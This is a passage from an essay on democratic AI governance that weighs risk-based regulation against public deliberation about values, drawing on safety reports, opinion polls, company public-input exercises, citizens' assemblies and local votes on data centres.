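The available cases don't show that value questions get more attention where officials say little about risk, which we would expect if risk language were the main thing keeping those questions out. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that African AI policy documents all present AI mainly as a means of development and treat safety unevenly and rather briefly. Yet the concentration of power and the erosion of democratic accountability are also less visible in the policy debate there. *The Stories We Govern By* describes how official US policy shifted in 2025 from limiting risks to winning a technological race. That February, the White House science office invited public comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. But the office asked which policies would keep America dominant in AI, so it had already chosen the goal.

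These comparisons are rough because the places and periods differ in many ways besides how officials talk about risk. Development is also itself a purpose that many voters may share. None of the studies counted value questions in the same way before and after a change in risk language.

Even so, commercial and geopolitical pressure explains the Senate hearings and recent American policy better than risk language does, because that pressure pushed aside objections about safety as well as values. The two explanations also overlap, since IBM used risk language to ask for narrower rules and politicians warn about the harm of falling behind China. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats an argument that rich countries' focus on existential risk increases investment in the digital economy while ignoring people who are already suffering. If that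 is right, fear of existential risk can add to the pressure to build AI.

Risk language has its clearest effect when a rule turns it into a checklist, as the EU's code of practice does. A company can then comply without justifying its model's purpose, however much newspapers and voters argue about that purpose. A government could test how much the wording matters by randomly dividing respondents to its next AI consultation into two groups. It would ask one group which risks worry them, and the other what they want AI to do and what they want people to keep doing. If the second group raised more questions about values but had no more effect on the decision, the obstacle would be how the government makes decisions, which new wording would not change.

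## What is the case for treating AI as a risk problem?

A regulator could have good reasons to start with risks, even though a consultation about what people want from AI might bring out more of their values. People who disagree about the good life have to live under the same rules, and some dangers have to be dealt with before those disagreements are settled.

### Agreeing without agreeing why

In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for cases in which people agree on what to do but not on why. One person may want to protect an endangered species out of a duty to nature, and another because it might yield a medicine. They can support the same law without deciding whose reason is right. Sunstein thought that courts and legislatures depend on such agreements, because a country that had to agree on a moral theory first would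 pass very few laws.

Treating AI as a risk problem seems well suited to preventing catastrophes. A bishop, a trade unionist and a libertarian have different ideas of a good society, but a man-made epidemic would wreck any society they might want. They can work together to stop AI from helping someone start an epidemic, even though discussing what AI is for might divide them at once.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to two groups of AI policy researchers, one concerned with present problems such as biased algorithms and the other with much more capable future systems. The paper recommends such an agreement when a disagreement is hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups might support limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. The first group would want to protect political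 freedom now, while the second might fear that one generation could use such systems to impose its values on all later ones.

Stix and Maas also give the best reply, describing three ways these agreements can fail. An agreement can be brittle because nobody has worked out its limits. Stuart Russell and Prince Harry both signed the 2025 call to halt superintelligence, but if researchers proved that superintelligence could be controlled, the signatories might split over whether to build it. A quick agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or people may agree only on vague terms, such as "responsible development", that commit nobody to anything.

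Stix and Maas therefore call these agreements a "stopgap". The bishop, the unionist and the libertarian would also have to decide how much privacy, money or medical progress to give up to make an epidemic less likely, and their values would matter again in that decision.

### Evidence as common ground

People need to know what AI is likely to do, whatever they want from it. According to China Daily, Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, said that policymakers should prioritise understanding the situation, wherever they stand on policy. The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers.

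A voter who hopes AI will free people from work and one who wants to protect skilled trades could both use the research summarised in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). When a machine takes over the expert parts of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment in that job tends to rise and wages tend to fall. When it takes over the simpler parts, employment tends to fall and wages tend to rise. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on total employment, but other studies found falling demand for young workers in the occupations most exposed to it.

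One reply is that somebody has to choose which facts to collect. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have studied the jobs AI might destroy more than the jobs it is creating. Some facts also depend on a prior judgement about what matters. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, so they must decide what it is before they can measure its loss. By contrast, they can already measure some losses of skill. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it.

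Clear evidence may also come too late for governments to act on it, as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's press release). A government that acts before the evidence is clear has to decide which mistake would be worse.

### Evidence as a check on bans

Requiring evidence can also stop officials from banning things for bad reasons. Suppose a health minister bans AI that reads scans because radiologists say it is unsafe. If the law requires evidence of harm, hospitals can demand the error rates and may discover that the ban mainly protects radiologists' incomes. The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that ruled against Europe's national bans on GM crops applied a similar test.

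But such a test favours whoever holds the evidence. AI developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose and how their models performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep much of this information private. A critic might fail to prove a harm because a company has not released the proof.

The test can exclude honest objections as well as self-interested ones, and trade law shows that other checks are possible. In 2009 the EU banned most seal products, largely because many Europeans found seal hunting cruel. In 2014 the WTO's appeals body accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect public morals, without requiring evidence that seal products were dangerous. But it ruled against the way the EU applied an exception for Inuit hunters, which in practice favoured Greenland over Canada. A court could review a ban on AI teachers similarly by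 asking whether the government had stated its real purpose and treated domestic and foreign companies alike.

### Minorities and majorities

Public decisions about values can be oppressive. Some "AI companion" apps, which offer chatbots designed for emotional engagement, have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users that Bengio and colleagues cite, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for using them. A majority of voters might find attachment to a chatbot pathetic and vote to ban the apps. A regulator who could act only against harm would first have to show that the apps hurt someone. That requirement protects people whose tastes most voters don't share.

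However, rights protect these users more than risk assessment does. An assessor who minimises total harm can also sacrifice a minority, as with the emergency line that missed fewer calls overall but twice as many from people who spoke English as a second language. Legislators and judges still have to make value choices when they decide what a right covers. Nor can individual freedom settle every question about AI. A person can decline an AI companion but cannot choose alone to live in an economy that still needs human workers. People have to make that decision together, although rights can limit what a majority may do.

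### Dangers that cannot wait

On 2 December 2026, the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #87*). If attackers might find the same weaknesses, it would be foolish to spend six months consulting citizens before replacing the encryption. Even without an emergency, major laws usually take years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

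In this case, though, acting quickly does little harm to democracy, because almost everyone wants bank accounts and medical records to stay private. People disagree much more about whether machines should do most human work, and that change would probably take years. The companies create part of the urgency themselves. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, told the UN Security Council that developers admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). A company that helped start the race shouldn't be able to cite it as a reason not to consult anyone.

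Legislators can prepare for real emergencies by giving an agency temporary powers in advance and reviewing its decisions afterwards. A short delay is also easier to reverse than some releases, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

### People who have no vote

Americans developed 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and the Chinese 24.2%, by the count Bengio and colleagues use. People in other countries live with the effects of those models but have no vote in American elections, and neither do people not yet born. Risk assessment may be fairer than a referendum among living Americans, because an assessor can give a death in Kenya the same weight as one in California, and a death in 2126 the same weight as one today.

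Assessors don't always do this, however. Many economists reduce the weight of future effects by a fixed percentage a year, called the *discount rate*. At a rate *r*, a harm of size *N* that occurs in *t* years has a present weight of

N / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>.

At a discount rate of 3%, 1,000 deaths a century from now count as much as 52 deaths today, and at 1% they count as much as 370. Interest rates can inform the choice of discount rate, but they cannot establish how much a future life should count.

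Counting harms also doesn't show what people in other countries or future generations would want. Someone born in 2126 might be glad never to need a job or might resent having no useful work. Governments can consult people in other countries, although international agreements take time and limit each country's freedom to follow its own values. For future generations, governments can try to avoid irreversible choices.

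### Sunstein on fear, and Kahan's answer

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argued that the public often fears the wrong things. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and a vivid outcome can make them ignore how unlikely it is. In October 2002, for instance, two snipers killed ten people in and around Washington, an area of about five million people. A resident's average chance of dying this way was about 1 in 500,000, yet schools cancelled outdoor events. Fear also spreads, because people take other people's alarm as evidence of danger.

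Sunstein proposed giving more power to experts insulated from political pressure and using *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares a rule's expected gains and losses, usually in money. He criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because bans create dangers too. A ban on medical AI, for example, could leave some diseases undetected. But he thought special precautions could be justified against possible catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. So even on Sunstein's account, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may not suit the danger of losing control of AI.

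Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that Sunstein treats people as "irrational weighers" who make mistakes when they compare costs and benefits. They see people as "cultural evaluators", whose sense of danger reflects their idea of a good society. They argue that this better explains why experts disagree and why conflicts over risk are so bitter. In their view, many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express values, so expert cost-benefit analysis "detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society".

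Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that culture influences fear mainly through faulty reasoning, for example when people adopt the beliefs of those around them. He said officials should respect people's values but could ignore their errors of fact. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing these perceptions as faulty reasoning. They added that cultural outlooks also influence experts' judgements.

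Kahan and colleagues then spent about ten years testing Sunstein's explanation. If hasty thinking caused the conflicts, people who reason carefully should agree more with one another and with the experts. But in several studies, the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most divided over issues such as climate change, fracking and concealed handguns, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016).

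These results are evidence against Sunstein's explanation, but they don't show that public fears are sound. If two groups of careful thinkers disagree about whether the climate is warming, at least one of them is wrong about a fact, and a government still needs to know which.

In a 2005 post on the law blog Balkinization, Kahan also defended Sunstein, suggesting that the language of costs and benefits helps people avoid conflict over values. Without it, each side might use the law to declare its own way of life superior. This resembles an incompletely theorized agreement, except that the parties to such an agreement usually know what they have set aside, while people who receive an expert's calculation may not know that it settled a dispute about values.

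### Both sides on AI companions

News reports have described people who became psychotic or killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A parent who has read two such stories may think the danger is common. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis, mania or a similar crisis, which would be about 490,000 of 700 million people. But some people in any population that large are in crisis, so the figure does not show that the chatbot caused their crises.

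Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, although they might amplify delusions in already vulnerable people. Chatbots designed for mental health care can also bring small to moderate improvements in depression. Sunstein would be right to want experts to weigh this evidence before a frightened legislature banned every chatbot that offers emotional support.

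Now suppose the parent says that a company should not sell a lonely teenager an imitation of love, even if the teenager feels better. An analyst could record the teenager's lower loneliness score as a benefit, but the parent objects that this kind of comfort should not count as a cure for loneliness. That objection is not a mistake about probabilities, and Kahan and Slovic would be right that officials should treat it as a view about how people ought to live.

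The same parent may hold both beliefs, and disliking the product may make the danger seem larger. An official can correct the parent's estimate of the danger and still take the other objection seriously.

### Does the Safety Report keep science and policy apart?

Bengio and colleagues try to separate scientific findings from policy choices. They summarise evidence about what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but make no specific policy recommendations. They leave open what level of risk is acceptable, noting that the answer may vary between regions. They hope governments will start from the same evidence and act on their own communities' values, which is close to the value-free ideal.

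They mostly keep to this division. IISD, a sustainability think tank, says they recommend several layers of safeguards. But the claim that several imperfect safeguards protect better than one is largely a technical finding. A government could accept it and still decide that the extra protection costs too much.

The division is weaker in the choice of topics. The 2026 Safety Report concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues reasonably explain that scientific understanding is most limited for emerging risks and that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover the wider effects. But a minister who reads only the 2026 report will learn much more about cyberattacks than about discrimination.

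The discussion of jobs also contains a value judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe the central challenge for policymakers as supporting workers "without stalling productivity growth". Most governments want that growth, but a government could choose to accept less of it in return for secure employment. The sentence would fit the report's own rule better if it began "For governments that want both". The section on autonomy, by contrast, shows that a risk assessment can cover concerns about how people live, although it treats autonomy mainly as something AI might damage.

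Bengio chairs the Safety Report, and his other work makes it harder for the public to separate the report's scientific findings from his own advocacy. He urged the UN Security Council to act, and he also co-chairs the UN panel. Scientists are entitled to campaign, and the report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. But people who hear his Security Council speech may assume that the scientific review supports everything he said.

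The UN panel has a wider remit that includes human rights, democracy, culture and "individual flourishing". This brings more of the public's concerns into a scientific assessment, but people who agree on the data can still disagree about what flourishing is. Scientists cannot choose measures of a good life on technical grounds alone, so an assessment that covers more topics needs to be more open about values.

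### Values can favour less caution

A debate about values may not slow AI down, although critics of risk framing often hope it will and some defenders of the framing fear it will. Liberty, equality, national pride and compassion for the sick can all be reasons to move faster. Sam Altman, for example, appealed to people's freedom to use AI when he said the world should accept some bad things happening.

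Valuing equality can have the same effect. In a foreword to the Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw links AI safety in poorer countries to fair access to data and computing power, and to "responsible openness" of models. Models that anyone can download are especially useful to people with few resources, but users can remove the safeguards more easily. Someone who cares a lot about equal access might therefore accept more misuse than someone who cares mainly about security.

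Considering values more fully can make an adviser less cautious. In the earlier example of two advisers on releasing an AI model, the more cautious one thought releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and so advised delay if the probability of danger was above 1%. If that adviser decides that unequal access makes delay 11 times as bad as first thought, the threshold rises to 11 / (11 + 99), or 10%.

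People who want the public to decide about values have to accept that the public might choose more danger than they would. Risk assessment doesn't guarantee protection either, because a higher estimate of the benefits can justify a riskier release.

### Which decisions suit a risk approach?

The case for treating AI as a risk problem is strongest where people agree on the harm and can measure it, or at least test the remedy. It is weakest where they disagree about what AI is for or which direction its development should take. Stirling argues that this direction is always a social choice, because a society that fully follows one path must give up some of what the others offered.

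| Decision | Case for a risk approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing encryption that AI has weakened | Strongest | Nearly everyone wants the same result, and specialists can test the replacement |
| Setting error checks for a fraud detector | Strong | Banks can count both kinds of error, although they must still decide how to weigh them |
| Stopping AI from helping people make biological weapons | Strong | People agree on the harm, even though the probabilities are uncertain |
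| Letting anyone download a powerful model | Mixed | Evidence on misuse helps, but people weigh equal access and security differently |
| Allowing AI companions for children | Mixed | Researchers can study distress and dependence, but not settle what friendship should be |
| Accepting more danger for faster medical progress | Weak | Forecasts clarify the exchange without showing whether it is worth making |
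| Choosing which kinds of AI to develop | Weakest | The choice depends on what people want AI to do |
| Giving most human work to machines | Weakest | Even a perfectly safe system would leave people divided over whether to do it |

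## What happens when citizens are asked to decide about AI?

Decisions about which kinds of AI to develop, or whether machines should do most human work, depend on what people want. By late 2026, pollsters, AI companies and governments had asked the public about AI, and dozens of American communities had voted on whether to accept the data centres that run it. These methods differ in who takes part, what participants may decide and who has to obey the result.

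| Method | Who takes part | What they may decide | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | One or two thousand people, for a few minutes | Which of the pollster's answers to pick | Nobody |
| Company exercise | Often about a thousand people, or the company's own users | How a chatbot or other product should behave | Nobody, unless the company agrees |
| Mini-public | Dozens or hundreds of people chosen by lot | What to recommend on the organiser's question | Usually nobody |
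| Local ballot measure | Every voter in a town or county who turns out | Whether to allow or subsidise data centres | The local government, if the measure is binding and lawful |

### How wording changes the majority

In autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, but the size of the majority depended on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the exact wording of five polls. Three took place within two weeks of each other in September: AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

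| Poll | Choices offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down |

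Quinnipiac and CBS offered nearly the same four choices about a week apart, yet the share who wanted companies to stop or slow down differed by 22 percentage points. The polls' margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points, combine to about 4.3 points (√(3.5² + 2.5²)), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The news that week or differences in how the pollsters found respondents may explain part of it. But Quinnipiac also attached a safety condition to stopping and slowing down, and CBS did not. Some people who would not give up AI may be willing to wait for a safety check.

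People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said it was developing too fast, but in the CBS poll only 41% wanted companies to stop or slow down.

Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. In the same poll, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The 63% may include people who mainly object to data centres, and the poll presented the pause as a safety measure.

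Polls are more informative when their questions include a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", though they weren't told how much slower. AP-NORC instead asked people to rate the importance of several aims. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the parties also gave similar importance to protecting workers and promoting innovation. Respondents could rate all three aims as important, even though a government may have to give up some innovation to protect jobs.

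*Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes polls as only broad indicators of how people may judge a proposal. Polls do show that many people distrust those now making decisions about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 39% told AP-NORC that neither main party could be trusted to handle AI well. But officials can ignore a poll. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

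### Writing rules for a chatbot

In a 2023 exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution" for a chatbot, a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train it. Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements, such as "the AI should not be toxic", and could add their own. Polis grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements that won broad support in every group.

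About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The researchers then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two did about equally well on tests of mathematics and language, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of a commercial model, Claude 3.

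The public constitution kept only statements that every group supported. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual rights or the other way round, so neither statement was included. The method is good at finding shared values, but it leaves out the disputes that a democracy most needs a way to settle. Jack Stilgoe, who had earlier followed the British nanotechnology dialogue, welcomes the attempt to involve the public. But in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*, he argues that AI companies are interested in "questions of design, not regulation", and would like to find a consensus they can align their systems to, although "politics is rarely that neat".

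The exercise also created no lasting right to take part. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and some outside experts, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI, among other things. The sample was huge, but it didn't include people who avoid AI.

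In 2023 OpenAI started a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In August 2025 OpenAI reported a second effort, which it called collective alignment. The company asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

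Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and rejected others. For instance, it declined to let its models produce more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of targeted persuasion. That may have been wise, but it shows the company treated the public's answers as advice. A change to the Spec also doesn't show how much the models' behaviour changed.

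In both companies' exercises, people could say how a chatbot should answer but had no way to tell either company not to build the next model.

### Panels chosen by lot

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU governments. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote recommendations for European policy. They accepted AI as an aid to people, provided that people kept the final say. But EU negotiators had agreed on the main text of the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, so the members were too late to influence Europe's main law on AI. No authority had promised to follow their advice.

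Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on larger forums. In a *deliberative poll*, the lab's usual method, a sample of people answer questions, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer again, so the lab can measure how opinions change. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in Meta's virtual reality services. The first forum on generative AI followed in October 2023, with more than 1,000 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

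Participants in the 2023 forum became more positive about AI's effects overall. They generally accepted chatbots that use past conversations or seem human, as long as users know. These results count against the fear that an informed public will simply reject new technology. However, the questions were about features of a product Meta was already launching, so they could not show whether participants wanted a world with humanlike chatbots at all.

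In 2025 the Stanford lab ran another forum, with several companies including Meta, on practical questions about AI agents, such as when an agent should ask for its user's approval. The companies were again already developing the product. The participants were in a similar position to the British citizens who ranked medical uses of nanotechnology, but those citizens were advising a public funder that had not yet chosen what to pay for.

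Governments have been slow to give such panels an official role. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Stanford lab and the French organisation Missions Publiques launched a coalition to bring together more than 10,000 people around the world to discuss AI. In July 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still recommending ways for the United Nations to include citizens' deliberation in its talks on AI governance.

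Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes a common complaint about public participation, that the institution's response to citizens' recommendations is "opaque or absent". Weinberg suggests publishing a record that traces each recommendation to a later decision or to the reason for rejecting it. Such a record would have helped the Belgian panel's members find out whether anyone had used their work, but it would not have obliged anyone to use it.

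### Voting on data centres

The clearest binding decisions have come from American towns. In April 2026, about two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure that Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, calls the first of its kind. It requires voters' approval for development incentives of $10 million or more, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Port Washington Passes Referendum On Data Center Deals* (2026). A huge data centre project already under way prompted the measure, but it restricts future projects. The news site NOTUS reports that a business association sued, arguing that the measure violates state law.

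Two months later, Monterey Park, California, became the first American city to ban data centres by public vote. The magazine Governing reports that 86% of votes in an early count favoured the ban. The city council had already banned data centres, but because voters approved this ban, only another ballot measure can lift it.

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments more closely. Elsewhere, voters approved five complete bans, in California, Florida and Ohio, and twelve partial bans. Some of the other measures only expressed opposition.

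Unlike the members of a panel, these voters could refuse a data center, and where the measures were binding, their local governments had to comply. But they were deciding only where data centers could be built. A company turned away by one town can try another, and residents of Monterey Park can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere.

Many voters also had local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns. A poll described in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) found that support for statewide moratoriums weakened if AI companies promised to pay for the electricity and reduce the environmental damage. For people who changed their minds, the objection was closer to what Friis and Riley call performance-based than to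 a rejection of AI. The vote counts can't show how many others would refuse a data centre on any terms because they dislike its purpose.

NOTUS quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who called a national moratorium "idiocy" because it would let China move faster. A town, by contrast, can refuse a data centre without worrying about losing an international race, which may be one reason local voters have had more influence than national opinion.

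### A ban that scientists alone could not lift

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban on developing superintelligence that could end only with scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. This would give the public a say over whether companies build the technology at all.

Both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted, so public opposition would keep it in place even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe. Scientists' doubts that anyone could control superintelligence would also be enough, however enthusiastic the public was.

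The statement does not define strong public buy-in or specify how to measure it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of Americans, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. If they still thought so after scientists had established its safety, at most 70% would accept it. That would be a landslide in an election, but the 30% who refused would matter to someone who thinks people must consent to a change this large. A poll of Americans also doesn't measure opinion in the rest of the world. And as the September polls showed, changing a few words might move the result across whatever threshold a government chose.

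The signatories have no power to impose the ban. To make the second condition work, a law or treaty would have to specify who votes, on what question and with what majority.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, soon after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would be representative of humanity and independent of AI companies and national governments.

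Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the race between companies. Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a *stag hunt* than to the *prisoner's dilemma* that many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them would prefer the stag, and they leave only if they stop trusting the others.

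To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a country, slowing down alone is worth 0, and racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average. That exceeds 3 when *p* is more than 3/4. So the country can choose to slow down without a world government forcing it to, as long as it is fairly sure its rival will slow down too.

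Landemore and Tang therefore propose assurance rather than coercion. Outside evaluators would check whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, and the assembly would give rival governments an account they could believe.

The argument depends on those payoffs. Suppose racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, because the winner takes a permanent lead. Racing is then better whether the rival slows down (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Better assurance would not help, since a country that was sure its rival would slow down would still do better by racing. Trump's remark about winning suggests that at least one government may see the race this way. Landemore and Tang could reply that an uncontrollable AI would ruin the winner too, which is true if the danger is as great as they fear. But this would change the two governments' choices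 only if they believed it as well.

In an essay published the previous month, Landemore gave more detail on how a related plan could become binding. AI companies would first use their chatbots, which reach about a billion people, to ask what AI should and should never do. Smaller groups would then discuss the results online, with help from AI. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could change or replace the earlier conclusions.

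Landemore compares the resulting "constitution" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. Anyone who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, favourable deals on chips and computing power, and diplomatic credibility. But it is mostly governments and companies that can withhold those things, so the plan needs support from some of the parties it is meant to restrain. The United States would be hard to punish this way because it has great influence over the supply of advanced chips.

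Allocating seats by population creates another difficulty. A global assembly of 1,000 people would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. American politicians might dismiss the result as foreign interference, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government.

The first stage also uses AI to describe what people want from AI. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the countries it compared. Weinberg adds that automated summaries tend to lose unusual views. For example, if 200 of 10,000 people raise a worry about one immigrant neighbourhood, it may be lost within a broad category such as "community impact". Landemore would use several models, report differences between regions and let people correct the text later. These steps should reduce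 the problems, but the companies would still control the models.

### Who gave sixty people a mandate?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if a mini-public's conclusions were binding, everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they had not elected. Members may also change their minds as they learn about a subject, so more useful discussions may leave their final views less like those of the public.

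Sample size also affects how well participants represent the population. A simple random sample of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and there is about a 30% chance that it will include no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population (0.98<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.30). Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups get them.

Landemore answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on and corrected them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because women won the vote through decades of organised campaigning. A better answer is to let the whole electorate vote on a panel's proposal, as Ireland has done, which either gives the proposal a mandate or shows that it lacks one. In 2018, 66% of Irish voters chose to remove the constitutional ban on abortion after a citizens' assembly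 had recommended change. In 2024, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly's work, although the government had altered the assembly's wording.

Critics also object that whoever organises a panel controls its agenda. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, whose organisation promotes citizens' assemblies. Chwalisz says that AI companies exclude key questions, treat the public's answers as advice and sometimes screen out people who know little about AI. Such screening is especially awkward if the subject is how AI should affect everyone's lives. She asks whether exercises run by the companies they are supposed to govern can ever be real oversight, but still considers them useful building blocks.

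Public bodies can also ask citizens a narrow question, so having a government ask instead of a company isn't enough. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot picks topics for temporary assemblies, and the regional parliament has to discuss the recommendations and explain any refusal. An AI company could adopt the same rules now. It would then probably have to answer questions about whether to build a product as well as how the product should behave.

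The most far-reaching criticism is that mini-publics can divert attention from parties, unions and social movements. Some political scientists argue that lasting groups make democracy work because their members share interests, bargain repeatedly with opponents and can punish a government that ignores them. A panel, by contrast, disbands after its last weekend. Its members also take part as individuals, so a warehouse worker and a warehouse owner each have one voice in the discussion, although the owner has far more power outside it.

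In 2023, Hollywood's unionised screenwriters struck for 148 days and won a contract that stopped studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Studios had to follow the contract, whereas no company exercise or citizens' panel on AI has produced a binding decision. But the union was bargaining for writers, and film audiences and people hoping to make films cheaply with AI had no part in the negotiations.

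Supporters of mini-publics can answer that most people affected by AI do not belong to any group that could strike, and that a sample chosen by lot gives them some voice. Stirling proposes that participants map their disagreements and leave the choice to politics, which would also address part of the criticism because parties and unions could then argue over the options. These replies seem right as long as the panel adds to the work of parties and unions. A government that used a panel's approval to avoid negotiating with a union would confirm the critics' fear.

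British Columbia, Canada, tried combining the two in 2004. It gave 160 citizens, nearly all chosen by lot, the power to write a referendum question on a new voting system. Parties and campaigners then debated it in public, and 57.7% of voters supported the change, just short of the 60% the government required. No government seems to have given citizens that power over a question about AI.
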